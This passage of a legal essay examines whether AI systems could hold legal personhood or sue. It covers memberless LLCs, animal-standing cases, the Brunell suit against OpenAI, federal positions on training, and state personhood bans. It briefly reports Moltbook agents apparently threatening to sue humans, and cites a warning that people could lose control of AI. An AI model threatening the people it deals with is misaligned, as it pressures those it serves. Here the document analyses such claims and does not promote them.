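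Compensating victims is the harder problem. Suppose a manufacturer puts €10,000 into a delivery robot's fund and the robot causes €1 million of damage. If the robot alone is liable, the victim loses €990,000 and the manufacturer loses only the €10,000. A law could require larger funds or keep the manufacturer liable for the rest, but then insurance would protect victims just as well without making the robot a legal person.

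The Commission never proposed the status. The Parliament returned to the idea in October 2020 only to reject it, so Ehrett is nearly right that it has not resurfaced in later resolutions. In one resolution that month, the Parliament said any reform should begin by making clear that AI systems "have neither legal personality nor human conscience". In another, on intellectual property, it considered legal personality for AI inappropriate and warned that granting it could weaken the incentives of human creators.

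### A company without members

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued since 2014 that software may not need a new statute because American company law already provides a legal form it could use. His four-step proposal uses the limited liability company, or LLC, a flexible kind of firm whose owners are called members.

1. A person sets up an LLC and is its only member.
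2. She adopts an operating agreement, the contract that governs the firm, under which the LLC must do whatever a particular program decides.
3. She transfers to the LLC the computers that the program runs on and any rights in its code.
4. She resigns, leaving a company with no members.

The LLC is already a legal person, and the software never becomes one. But no human can overrule the software any longer, so in practice it controls how the company's rights are used. The charter here would be a form that a human filed with a state official.

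The proposal depends on the final step. Under a model statute that many states have adopted in some version, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern reads this as a default rule that the operating agreement can replace, because the statute does not list it among the rules members cannot change. Where a state requires members, he suggests setting up two companies that own each other.

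Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who has written about AI regulation, replied that no reasonable court would read the statutes this way. Legislatures wrote them for businesses that people own, and a gap in a list of mandatory rules is weak evidence that legislatures meant to free companies from human control. I expect most judges would agree, if only because they can order a company to dissolve.

Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, objected for nearly the opposite reason. He thought the method would work and criminals would be among the first to use it, since a program cannot go to prison and has no fear of losing its money. He doubted that any single state could stop it, because states compete for companies' registration fees and a founder could file somewhere more permissive.

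Even if Bayern is right about company law, his LLC might have fewer rights than an ordinary one. It would have the capacities the statute grants. But Field and Alito gave corporations constitutional and religious protection for the sake of the people in them, and this company would have no people in it. A court could let it own a warehouse but see no reason to let it finance an election campaign.

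It would gain little from copyright law either. The company could buy copyrights from human authors and enforce them, but it could not claim the program's writing as work made for hire, since Millett held that an employer's copyright begins with a human creator. The company's legal personhood would not depend on the program having learned anything. A founder could put a thermostat in charge by the same four steps, and on Bayern's reading the company would still be a legal person.

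## Whether an AI system could bring a lawsuit

Bayern's memberless company could sue, because any company can. If a model sued in its own name rather than through a company, a judge would have to decide whether software qualifies as a plaintiff under the ordinary rules. American courts have already applied those rules to whales, a monkey and several other animals.

### What a plaintiff needs

A plaintiff in a US federal court must first satisfy Article III of the Constitution, which lets federal courts decide only "cases" and "controversies". *Cetacean Community v. Bush*, a 2004 appeals ruling about whales reprinted by FindLaw, gives the test. The plaintiff must have a concrete injury that has happened or is about to happen. The defendant's conduct must have caused the injury in a way that can be traced, and a judgment must be likely to remedy it.

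A law must also give the particular plaintiff a claim, a requirement lawyers often call statutory standing. The Copyright Act, for example, lets the owner of an exclusive right sue for infringement, but not a reader upset that a favourite novel was pirated.

The plaintiff also needs the legal capacity to sue. Under Rule 17 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, an individual's capacity depends on the law of her home state, and a corporation's depends on the law under which it was formed. For most other parties, capacity depends on the law of the state where the court is located.

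Finally, a party who cannot conduct a case needs someone else to do it. Rule 17 allows a guardian or a "next friend" to sue on behalf of "a minor or an incompetent person". A next friend pursues the claim without becoming a party to it.

A baby who inherits the copyright in her grandmother's novel does not need to understand the book to sue a publisher that prints it without permission. She has lost royalties, the Copyright Act gives owners a claim, and her father can sue on her behalf as her next friend.

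Congress can give a new kind of plaintiff a claim by statute, but it cannot open the federal courts to a plaintiff who fails the constitutional test in Article III.

### Whales and a Hawaiian bird

The plaintiff in the 2004 case was the Cetacean Community, a name that a self-appointed lawyer had chosen for all the world's whales, porpoises and dolphins. The US Navy had developed a sonar for finding quiet submarines, with pulses that can travel hundreds of miles under water. The lawyer alleged that these pulses damaged the animals' tissue and disrupted their feeding and mating, and asked the court to make President George W. Bush and his defence secretary review the use of the sonar in wartime.

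The Ninth Circuit saw nothing in Article III that would stop Congress from authorising a suit in an animal's name. Federal courts already hear suits in the names of companies, trusts and ships, and of infants and adults who cannot manage their own affairs.

The whales lost because no statute gave them a claim. The Endangered Species Act, for example, lets "any person" sue to enforce it, and its definition of "person" ends with "any other entity subject to the jurisdiction of the United States". The judges wrote that animals are "the protected rather than the protectors" under the Act, and they found no hint that the definition covers an endangered animal.

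A lawyer for an AI system would want to quote the passage on companies and ships, because the judges did not ask whether any of these plaintiffs could think. The ships are a weaker example than they look. The Ninth Circuit cited a 1954 collision case in which a ship appeared as the injured party, but Alexander and colleagues argue that suits against objects don't give the objects standing. They point to *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* (1828). Its title names the wine only because such cases let a court decide who gets the goods when the owner is absent or unknown.

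The whales' lawyer also relied on a 1988 opinion in which the Ninth Circuit wrote that the palila, an endangered Hawaiian honeycreeper, "wings its way into federal court as a plaintiff in its own right". Nobody in that case had questioned the bird's standing, and the case could go ahead without it because environmental groups had also sued. At least two trial courts nevertheless relied on the remark to hold that animals could sue under the Endangered Species Act. In 2004 the Ninth Circuit called its earlier words "little more than rhetorical flourishes" and held that they were not binding.

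People who worry about Judge Alsup's comparison of an AI model to an aspiring writer could fairly cite the palila case, because some courts did let some animals sue based on a judge's figure of speech. But the Ninth Circuit rejected that right the first time it had to decide the question.

### The monkey's copyright claim

The monkey whose self-portraits Slater published was a crested macaque named Naruto, who lived on a reserve in Sulawesi, Indonesia. In 2015 the animal-rights organisation PETA, acting as Naruto's next friend, sued Slater and two companies. A researcher who had studied Naruto since his birth joined the suit but later withdrew.

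In the Ninth Circuit's *Naruto v. Slater* (2018), Judge Carlos Bea held that Naruto, a monkey, had constitutional standing. The complaint alleged that Naruto owned the photographs and had suffered economic harm, which a judgment declaring him the owner could remedy. Bea thought the court's earlier whale decision was wrong and urged the court to reconsider it, but he had to follow it because a three-judge panel is bound by the decisions of earlier panels. A judge then called for a larger panel to rehear the case, according to the Animal Legal Defense Fund's *En Banc Review Requested in “Monkey Selfie” Copyright Case*, but the court declined.

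Naruto, the macaque in *Naruto v. Slater*, lost because the Copyright Act did not authorize him to sue. Judge Bea applied a rule from an earlier decision about whales, *Cetacean Community v. Bush*, that animals can sue under a statute only if Congress plainly says so. The Copyright Act contains no such statement, and Bea inferred from its provisions on widows and children that it excludes non-humans. Judge Millett drew the same inference seven years later in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*.

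PETA objected that the Act does not expressly authorise companies to sue either. Bea replied that the Supreme Court already treats companies as persons, and that humans form and own them. This does not fully answer the objection, because it explains why companies deserve different treatment without showing that the Act's wording provides it. Bea's reasoning would not help an AI system much, though. Humans build and own AI systems too, but a company's owners use its lawsuits to protect their own investment, while the owner of a model can already sue in her own name.

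The judges also agreed that PETA could not represent Naruto as his next friend. It claimed no closer relationship with him than with any other animal, and no statute or rule authorizes next friends for animals. PETA had meanwhile settled with Slater, who promised a quarter of his earnings from the book to charities that protect macaque habitat. PETA then asked the court to dismiss Naruto's appeal, although Naruto was not a party to the settlement. Bea wrote that PETA seemed to be using him as "an unwitting pawn in its ideological goals".

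Judge N. R. Smith would have dismissed the case for lack of a proper representative, without considering the Copyright Act. He wrote that "we have no idea" whether animals want to own copyrights or open bank accounts for their royalties. Adults representing a human infant can at least rely on what people generally want.

An AI system could answer Smith's question in fluent English, but the answer would be poor evidence because whoever writes the system's instructions can make it ask for a bank account or say that it has no use for one. This makes an AI system even easier to use as a pawn than a monkey is.

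### Happy the elephant

The Nonhuman Rights Project tried to win a right for Happy, an Asian elephant who had lived at the Bronx Zoo since 1977, by presenting evidence about her mind. In 2018, having already lost its chimpanzee cases, it sought habeas corpus to have her moved to a sanctuary. In a 2005 test, researchers had put a white cross on Happy's head where she could see it only in a mirror, and she repeatedly touched it with her trunk, a standard sign of self-recognition. Elephant scientists supported the request with statements on memory, empathy and planning.

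In *Nonhuman Rights Project v. Breheny* (2022), New York's highest court voted five to two to reject a habeas corpus claim brought on behalf of Happy, an elephant. Chief Judge Janet DiFiore accepted that elephants are intelligent and deserve compassion, but held that habeas corpus protects the liberty of human beings. As in the chimpanzee cases, more evidence of intelligence would not have changed the result. DiFiore also noted that animals cannot bear legal duties, and that a ruling for Happy would call into question the keeping of pets and farm animals. She wrote that any such change was for the legislature to make.

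Judge Rowan Wilson, dissenting, replied that courts had used habeas corpus to free enslaved people, and to release wives and children from the control of husbands and fathers, when the law gave them few rights. In his view, a judge need not first decide whether Happy is a person, and evidence about her mind matters because it helps show how confinement affects her. Advocates for AI systems could build on that argument, but they would need to show that a system suffers from being kept on a company's servers. A finding that it learned from books would not show that.

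### Lawsuits brought for AI systems

Thaler brought his American copyright and patent cases in his own name, so they did not test whether a machine could be a plaintiff. In a Vermont case that came closer, Seth Brunell, a user of OpenAI's software, asked a state court in March 2026 for an emergency order to stop the company from altering its language model. He said he had identified four entities in the software, called Alara, Lyra, Kael and Ember, and that the changes would harm or destroy them. Brunell was the plaintiff, but he claimed to act as the entities' guardian.

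In *Seth Brunell v. Open AI Opco, LLC* (2026), Judge Daniel Richardson of the Vermont Superior Court refused the emergency order, writing that the request "skips several ontological and legal steps". Brunell had presumed that the entities were autonomous beings with free will, that their rights would override OpenAI's right to control its software, that they could appoint him, and that the law allowed him to represent them.

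Richardson denied the emergency order without having to resolve any of these questions. Brunell was not a lawyer and had no standing to bring claims on behalf of "someone/something else". His own loss appeared to be a stream of income, which money could replace, so it did not justify an emergency order. The denial did not end the case, and Richardson said he would hold a hearing once Brunell had formally served the papers on OpenAI.

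There is less evidence for a lawsuit by an AI agent itself. Soon after Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in early 2026, screenshots circulated of agents threatening to sue humans, and the betting site Polymarket took wagers on when one would. Artificial Lawyer's *Moltbook* (2026), a trade-press article, mentions "what appeared to be a lawsuit against a human" but calls it a stunt, since an agent is neither a person nor a company. It explains that people give the agents their personas, sometimes to shock, and get the behaviour they asked for. That supports the worry about pawns, but it does not show that a court has accepted an agent as a plaintiff.

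Courts also have to decide who is responsible when an agent does something unlawful. An August 2026 report in Techdirt's *Negligence stories* covers a Ninth Circuit ruling that, under the federal hacking law, a person does the "accessing", not the AI agent. According to the report, the harder problem is working out which person. The ruling interprets a single statute, but it attributes the agent's actions to a person, which would not help a lawsuit by an agent over its own work.

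### An agent sues over its repair manual

Suppose an AI agent, working without human direction, writes a manual on repairing old bicycles. A firm copies it and sells 2,000 copies at $10 each. The woman who runs the agent hires a lawyer and sues the firm in federal court in San Francisco, naming the agent as the only plaintiff and herself as its next friend.

The suit might pass the constitutional test. The complaint alleges that the agent owns the manual and that the firm's copying cost it $20,000 in sales, a loss that damages would compensate. The Ninth Circuit held that similar allegations were enough in Naruto's case. But that precedent covers animals, and judges who think it mistaken could refuse to extend it to software, reasoning that an agent cannot lose money if it cannot own any. The precedent would not bind courts outside the Ninth Circuit.

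The claim under the Copyright Act fails. Only an owner can sue, and the agent claims to own the manual because it wrote it, but the D.C. Circuit has held that an author must be human. That decision does not bind a judge in San Francisco, who would start from the case of Naruto, a monkey. The claim would still fail there, because the Act does not authorise software to sue, just as it does not authorise monkeys to.

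If the woman had written the manual herself and tried to transfer the copyright to the agent, the manual would have a human author, but the agent would need the legal ability to own property. She would do better to keep the copyright and sue in her own name.

The agent would also lack capacity. It is neither an individual nor a corporation, so under Rule 17 the judge would look to California law, and the woman would have to find something there that lets software sue. In 1993 a federal court in Massachusetts faced a similar problem with Kama, a dolphin that an aquarium had transferred to the Navy. Like the agent, Kama had an owner, and the court held that the dolphin could not sue, partly because the law treats animals as their owners' property. It allowed Kama's name to be removed from the title of the case.

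The woman could not serve as next friend either, because the agent is neither a minor nor an incompetent person. On Bea's approach, this alone would not end the case, since a lawyer might protect the agent's interests well enough. But the lawyer would take instructions from the woman, and she would presumably collect the money.

Congress could give AI agents the capacity to sue, a representative and a claim under the Copyright Act, unless the Constitution requires authors to be human. It is uncertain whether that would be enough. The whale decision implies that Article III would allow such suits, but Smith had "grave doubts" that even an express statute could let next friends sue for animals.

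The agent would still lose even if the Supreme Court had ruled a year earlier that models learn from books just as people do. Its injury depends on lost sales, its claim on who owns the manual, and its capacity to sue on California law. The next-friend rule depends on the word "person", so the baby who inherited a novel can use it before she has learned to read. The ruling could even hurt the agent. If the firm had copied the manual to train its own model, the firm's lawyers would cite the ruling as a reason to excuse the copying.

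## What governments say about training and AI personhood

The agent that wrote the bicycle manual could sue only if a legislature changed the law. Four US states have instead passed laws that bar AI systems from legal personhood, and lawmakers in at least three others have proposed similar measures. Federal officials have defended training on copyrighted works, and President Donald Trump did so by comparing it to reading a book.

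These positions are compatible as long as the freedom to train belongs to a company and not to the model.

### Trump on reading and paying

Trump spoke in Washington on 23 July 2025 (Office of the Federal Register, *Remarks on Signing Executive Orders at the Artificial Intelligence Summit*, 2025). According to the transcript in *President Trump's Comments on Copyright & AI (excerpt)*, published by the think tank IPI, he said that nobody could run a successful AI program while paying for "every single article, book or anything else that you've read or studied". He added that gaining knowledge from a book does not mean the reader has violated copyright law.

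Trump's "you" first means whoever runs the AI program, then an ordinary person with a book. Later "you read something, and it goes into this vast intelligence machine", as if the machine stored what somebody else had read. At the end, someone reads an article and learns from it, and the country then has to "allow AI to use that pool of knowledge" without negotiating thousands of contracts. Taken literally, the AI gets permission for learning that a person does. Sam Altman's remark that AI should be allowed to read the internet has a similar problem, and neither man seems to have meant that software should hold rights. Trump's reasons were practical. He thought paying for everything was "not doable" and said China wasn't doing it.

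He also conceded that "you can't copy or plagiarize an article", apparently referring to what an AI system produces. By the time the system produces anything, the developer has already copied the article to train it.

Publishers Weekly's *Trump's AI Action Plan Would Nuke Copyright Law* (2025) describes the remarks as apparently unscripted, and eWeek's *Trump* notes that the administration's AI Action Plan, the subject of the speech, does not directly address copyright. The remarks did not change any law. They are good evidence that the comparison appeals to politicians, but they show little about what the government thinks the comparison implies.

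### OpenAI's "freedom to learn"

OpenAI had asked the administration for help with copyright four months earlier, in a submission to the White House science office, which was gathering ideas for the Action Plan. OpenAI (2025) put its copyright proposals under the heading "Promoting the Freedom to Learn". It wrote that its models "learn from the works" and extract patterns from them, and that it trains the models not to reproduce those works for the public.

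The heading leaves open whose freedom this is, but earlier in the document OpenAI urges the government to secure "Americans' freedom to learn from AI" and to preserve "American AI models' ability to learn from copyrighted material". OpenAI attributes the freedom to people and an ability to models, much as a camera has the ability to take photographs. It also calls its systems "our tools", which developers and users should be free to direct. This is the tool view of the human-learning analogy, although a reader who saw only the heading could easily miss it.

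Much of OpenAI's argument concerns China. OpenAI warned that if Chinese developers could train on anything and American companies had no fair use defence, "the race for AI is effectively over". This argument does not depend on whether training resembles human learning. OpenAI also asked the government to monitor pending lawsuits and intervene where principles that favour innovation were at risk.

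A year later, the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a set of recommendations to Congress, defended training without comparing it to human learning. The administration wrote that it "believes" training on copyrighted material is lawful, acknowledged arguments to the contrary, and said the courts should decide. It asked Congress not to interfere with that decision, but said Congress could consider letting copyright owners bargain with AI companies as a group without breaking antitrust law. The document contains nothing about AI personhood.

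### Joan Didion in the Justice Department's filing

On 1 September 2026, the U.S. Department of Justice urged Judge Stein, who is hearing the OpenAI litigation, to reject any argument that training on copyrighted text is unlawful. Its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) quotes the White House's recommendations for the claim that training "does not violate copyright laws", but omits the word "believes" and the recommendations' acknowledgement that others disagree.

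The department's main argument is that training and output are separate uses, so a court must judge each by itself. Training involves copying whole articles but shows none of them to the public. A chatbot's answers do reach the public, but most resemble the original articles too little to infringe, and copyright does not protect a genre they may share. The department calls Judge Chhabria's theory of market dilution "deeply flawed" because the theory combines the copying done in training with the competition from output.

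The department's lawyers gave the example of the writer Joan Didion, who as a teenager typed out Ernest Hemingway's stories "to learn how the sentences worked". They argued that, on Chhabria's logic, she would have owed Hemingway something every time she published, because her training and her writing would count as one use and her work competed with other authors' work. They then quoted Judge Alsup's statement that charging people each time they draw on a book "would be unthinkable".

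Didion is a better example than Alsup's aspiring writer in one respect, because she made copies. The Copyright Office had objected that a student cannot copy a library to educate herself. Didion copied at least part of one to teach herself, and few people would want to see her sued. But the department cites no decision holding that her typing was lawful, and typing out a few stories at home is closer to the private sketching that Jane Ginsburg accepted than to copying billions of words for a training set.

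The example also misses Chhabria's main concern, which was volume. Didion could write only so many books.

If Stein ignored the paragraph about Didion, the department's argument would lose little more than an illustration. It would still rest on the distinction between training and output, the Google Books decision, and the requirement that an infringing work be substantially similar to the original. Elsewhere, the filing describes models as learning "statistical patterns in written text", without any claim about people.

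The department's argument relies much more on the people who use language models. "Human beings create original works using LLMs," it writes, and it gives examples. Writers at The New York Times use the models to plan and edit articles. An independent writer who used to teach physics used one to dispute common claims about how much water data centres use. A small publisher can illustrate an article without paying for a photograph. The department treats the model as "a sophisticated tool" that people use to create works, to the public's benefit.

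That emphasis is in tension with the government's position in Jason Allen's case, where it denies that Allen was the author of a picture he generated by entering 624 prompts. The two positions can be reconciled, since a journalist who edits her own article with a model's help has contributed plenty of her own expression, and the Copyright Office would register the article. But some of the works that the department credits to human beings may have no author under the government's own test.

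Stein does not have to follow the filing. ChatGPT Is Eating the World reports that Ross Intelligence also pointed the Third Circuit to it, and Ross lost there.

### What the state measures do

The federal government has left AI personhood to the states, which have used several different kinds of wording.

| State | Status | What the measure does |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Law since 2022 | Denies personhood to AI, environmental elements, nonhuman animals and inanimate objects |
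| North Dakota | Law since 2023 | Leaves AI, environmental elements, animals and inanimate objects out of the state code's definition of "person" |
| Utah | Law since 2024 | Forbids government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood in AI, land, bodies of water, plants, nonhuman animals and several other things |
| Tennessee | Law since April 2026 | Leaves AI, algorithms, software, hardware and machines out of the state code's definition of "person" |
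| Oklahoma | Bill, not passed by late April 2026 | Would deny personhood to AI, environmental elements, nonhuman animals and inanimate objects |
| Ohio | Bill in a House committee | Would deny AI personhood, property, marriage and company offices, and declare it nonsentient |
| Kentucky | Proposal announced in September 2026 | Would confirm that AI is not a person and cannot shield anyone from criminal liability |

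The lists in the Idaho, North Dakota and Utah laws suggest that lawmakers were thinking about rivers and animals at least as much as software. Idaho passed its law before ChatGPT's public release and three years before any judge compared Claude with an aspiring writer, so the law cannot have been a response to the training rulings.

Tennessee's definition of "person" excludes AI systems, so a state statute that gives a right to "any person" does not give it to an AI system. This is weaker than a ban, because legislators could still pass a statute that explicitly gives AI systems a right, and the definition does not directly affect judge-made rules. Utah's wording is stricter because it also forbids recognizing AI systems as persons.

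The Tennessee measure became narrower in the legislature. Its sponsors announced in the Tennessee House GOP's *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) that it would exclude AI from the legal meaning of "life" and "natural persons" as well as "person". The law firm Orrick still describes the law that way, but FastDemocracy (2025) reproduces a summary of the enacted version that mentions only "person", so Orrick's entry probably reflects an earlier draft. The House passed the measure 93 to 2 and the Senate passed it 26 to 6.

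Lawmakers have been careful to protect companies' legal status. The definition of "person" in the Tennessee General Assembly's *Senate Bill 837* (2025), as first filed, begins by including corporations, firms and associations. Oklahoma's bill, according to BillTrack50, would not change the status of existing companies and other legal entities. This leaves room for Shawn Bayern's method of putting software in charge of a company without members, because the company is the legal person.

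*H. B. No. 469*, a bill in the Ohio General Assembly, would bar AI systems from serving as directors, officers or managers of any company, and any attempt to appoint one would be void. The bill would also bar AI systems from owning or controlling property, including intellectual property.

Neither pending bill looks close to passing. LegiList's *HB 3546* (2026) shows that the Oklahoma bill's last action, on 21 April 2026, left it on general order, the list of measures waiting for a floor vote. The state's constitution requires the regular session to end in May. The Ohio bill was still in the House committee in late November 2026, according to the Ohio General Assembly's status page, *Declare A.I. systems nonsentient; prohibit legal personhood*. It belongs to the 2025–2026 assembly, so it has only weeks left to pass.

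### Declaring that AI is not conscious

Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have denied AI systems legal personhood without taking a view on whether they are conscious.

Ohio's bill would declare AI systems "nonsentient entities for all purposes" under state law and bar anyone from treating them as having consciousness or self-awareness. The legislature can tell its courts to proceed on that basis, just as it can tell them to treat a company as a person, but the declaration would still be false if an AI system became conscious.

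The declaration that AI is nonsentient for all purposes would also obstruct legal protections that a personhood ban alone would allow. States punish cruelty to dogs without making dogs legal persons, and a future legislature or court might want to protect AI systems in a similar way. Lawmakers would first have to repeal the declaration or make an exception. The declaration would also block Katherine Forrest's argument in cases under Ohio law, because her argument starts from sentience.

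The same Ohio bill defines AI as software or a machine "capable of simulating humanlike cognitive functions, including learning or problem solving". The drafters evidently saw no difficulty in saying that AI systems learn, or at least imitate learning, while denying them every right on the list. Another bill before the Tennessee General Assembly (2026), as filed, defined training as teaching an AI system to "learn from data", without describing the learning as simulated. It would also have let a court order a developer to retrain a system that broke the rules. In the same session the legislature voted by large majorities that AI is not a person.

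Lawmakers can therefore describe training as learning and still refuse AI systems personhood, and the word "learn" caused no visible problems in these two bills. In these measures and policy statements, no one has yet defended both positions together and explained how they are compatible. Federal officials have argued about training and said little about personhood, while the states have mostly done the opposite.

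### Why sponsors want the laws

The sponsors of Tennessee's bill, Michele Reneau and Mark Pody, gave several reasons for it. They said companies had appointed robots as chief executives, people had tried to run chatbots for office in Wyoming and abroad, and people, including teenagers, had killed themselves after forming intense attachments to AI companions. Pody also wanted to separate man-made systems from "God-created life".

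Cody Maynard, the Republican behind Oklahoma's bill, said that rights come from the Creator and not from government, and that AI should "not replace human responsibility" (Oklahoma House of Representatives, *Maynard Files Trio of AI Safeguards*, 2026). After the bill passed its first committee, he said it would stop people from using AI "to claim legal standing or avoid accountability" (Oklahoma House of Representatives, *Maynard AI Safeguards Pass First Committee*, 2026). Democrats have also sponsored these bills, including Amanda Clinton in Oklahoma (BillTrack50) and Adrielle Camuel of Lexington in Kentucky (James, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, 2026). Buczek (2026), in *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility*, describes Camuel's aim as ensuring that nobody escapes criminal responsibility just because they used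 AI to commit the crime.

None of these sponsors mentions copyright, training on books or any judge's comparison of a model with a reader in their published statements. They raise concerns about ballots, robot executives and chatbot companions, so the training rulings apparently worried them less. If the human-learning analogy were already pushing the law toward personhood, opponents of personhood would have an obvious reason to complain about it, as Joseph Gordon-Levitt did. But press releases are short, so the omission proves little.

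In Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (2026), Maynard says that AI is a man-made tool and should not have "any more rights than a hammer would". Andrew Ng had earlier used a hammer analogy to defend training. A legislator could accept both analogies without contradiction, since in each case only the person using the tool has rights.

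### Whether a ban keeps people accountable

The sponsors' most practical reason is accountability, which has some support from economics. *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (Solum, 2026) reproduces the abstract of a paper by Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank. Zucca treats AI personhood as a grant of limited liability and asks when owners would still take enough care. He points out that AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so an owner can divide one business among many of them, each with very little money.

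Suppose an owner runs 1,000 AI agents backed by $5 million. If they all belong to one firm and an agent causes $1 million of damage, the firm can pay. If each agent is a separate legal person with $5,000, the victim can collect only $5,000 and has no claim on the other $4,995,000. Requiring every entity to hold a minimum sum helps less than it seems to, because it only changes how much money each entity holds.

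Zucca's second point is that many agents run on the same model, so a single defect can make all 1,000 fail at once. Insurance that relies on spreading separate risks would therefore not work well. The model's developer is best placed to prevent such a failure, but under current rules bears only a small part of the harm.

These are good reasons not to make each agent a person, but a ban leaves much of the problem unsolved. The same owner can already form 1,000 limited liability companies, for the filing fees, and have each one operate an agent. The gap Zucca sees in developers' liability already exists, even though no AI system is a person anywhere in the United States. Tennessee's definition does not specify who must pay when an AI system hurts someone.

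Ohio's bill tries to make owners and users liable for harm that their AI systems cause, and developers liable for defective design. A company could not avoid liability by calling its system "aligned" or "ethically trained". A victim could also hold a parent company liable by showing that it had deliberately underfunded an AI subsidiary to avoid paying damages, as with the 1,000 entities. These sections would do more for accountability than the ones on personhood.

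### Are the bans premature?

The simplest criticism of laws banning AI personhood is that they are unnecessary. Courts have not needed a ban to refuse to let AI systems be authors or inventors, and the Vermont judge who heard Seth Brunell's request on behalf of four "entities" did not need one either.

A more serious complaint is that the laws decide the question before the evidence is available. Forrest would give AI systems the benefit of the doubt about sentience, but a ban denies them personhood however strong the evidence. It would also prevent a court from considering even the most sympathetic of the companion robots that Alexander and colleagues imagine.

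The bans may also be broader than their supporters intended. If the legislature in Idaho or Utah wanted an AI system to hold a compensation fund for accident victims, as the European Parliament once considered, it would have to make an exception to the law.

Pody replies that lawmakers should draw the line while AI is "still in its infancy". *The Rights Monster* (2026), by Erik Hoel of Bicameral Labs and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, defends refusing personhood more fully. Hoel and Aguirre do not rule out artificial consciousness, but they argue that the design of current neural networks makes it unlikely. They think that even if these systems were conscious, it would be the wrong kind of consciousness to support personhood, partly because frontier systems increasingly operate as swarms and not as individuals. They also oppose giving AI systems the kind of legal personhood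 that companies have. They warn that people could lose control of AI, and they recommend avoiding the "slippery slope" and keeping natural persons in charge.

Judges extended corporate rights well beyond what the charters granted, which gives some weight to the worry about a slippery slope. An explicit ban would make it harder for judges to extend an AI system's status in the same way, because they would first have to explain why the ban did not apply.

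On balance, the supporters have the stronger argument about timing, at least for plain personhood bans. These bans take almost nothing away from today's systems, and legislatures can change them if better evidence appears. The critics have a stronger case against Ohio's declaration, which would commit the state to an answer on a scientific question. They could add that repeal depends on somebody asking for it, and an AI system with no vote and no standing would have to rely on people to ask.

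### What a state ban cannot do

Copyright is federal law, so Congress decides, within the limits of the Constitution, who can be an author, and federal courts interpret the statute. If Congress amended the Copyright Act to recognise AI authors, Tennessee's definition of "person" would not prevent it, since that definition applies only to Tennessee's own code. The same is true of patents. A state also cannot forbid a federal judge to compare a model with a reader when deciding whether training is fair use.

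Ohio's bill would assign everything an AI system generates to the person responsible for developing, deploying or operating it, but these may be three different people, and the bill does not specify which one. More fundamentally, a story that a model wrote by itself has no copyright under the human-authorship rule, so Ohio would have no copyright to assign.

An AI plaintiff would still depend on state law, which normally determines whether software can own property, make a contract or inherit. Under Rule 17, state law would also normally determine its capacity to sue, even in a federal copyright case. If the owner of the bicycle-repair agent wrote the manual herself and tried to transfer the copyright to the agent, a ban like Utah's would probably defeat the transfer. States can also regulate matters close to copyright. Orrick lists a 2024 Tennessee law that makes a person's voice and likeness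 her property and lets her sue people who distribute tools designed mainly to imitate them without permission. Tennessee's legislators have thus both restricted some uses of AI and denied it personhood, which suggests that the debates over training and personhood don't simply divide people into supporters and opponents of AI.

Forrest would rely on the Fourteenth Amendment, but a state cannot decide who counts as a "person" under it. The amendment protects people against the states, and it could not do so if a state could choose whom it covered. In the unlikely event that an AI system persuaded the Supreme Court that the amendment covered it, the system could use the amendment to challenge a state statute that denied it personhood. Oklahoma's bill would also bar AI personhood under the state's own constitution, but an ordinary statute cannot control what a constitution means.

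One state's law also has little effect on the others. As Lynn LoPucki warned about memberless companies, a founder can register wherever the rules are most permissive.

Congress could override some of these measures. The White House wants it to displace state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" and says states should not regulate AI development. Changing the definition of "person" burdens developers very little, but Ohio's requirements to supervise AI systems and report serious accidents would be at greater risk of being overridden. The administration would still let states enforce their general laws against fraud and harm to consumers.

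No legislature can bind the next one. Tennessee could delete its definition by an ordinary vote, and a later statute could override a ban that applies "notwithstanding any other law" if it did so clearly. Only a state constitutional amendment would be harder to undo, and none of these states has adopted one on AI personhood.
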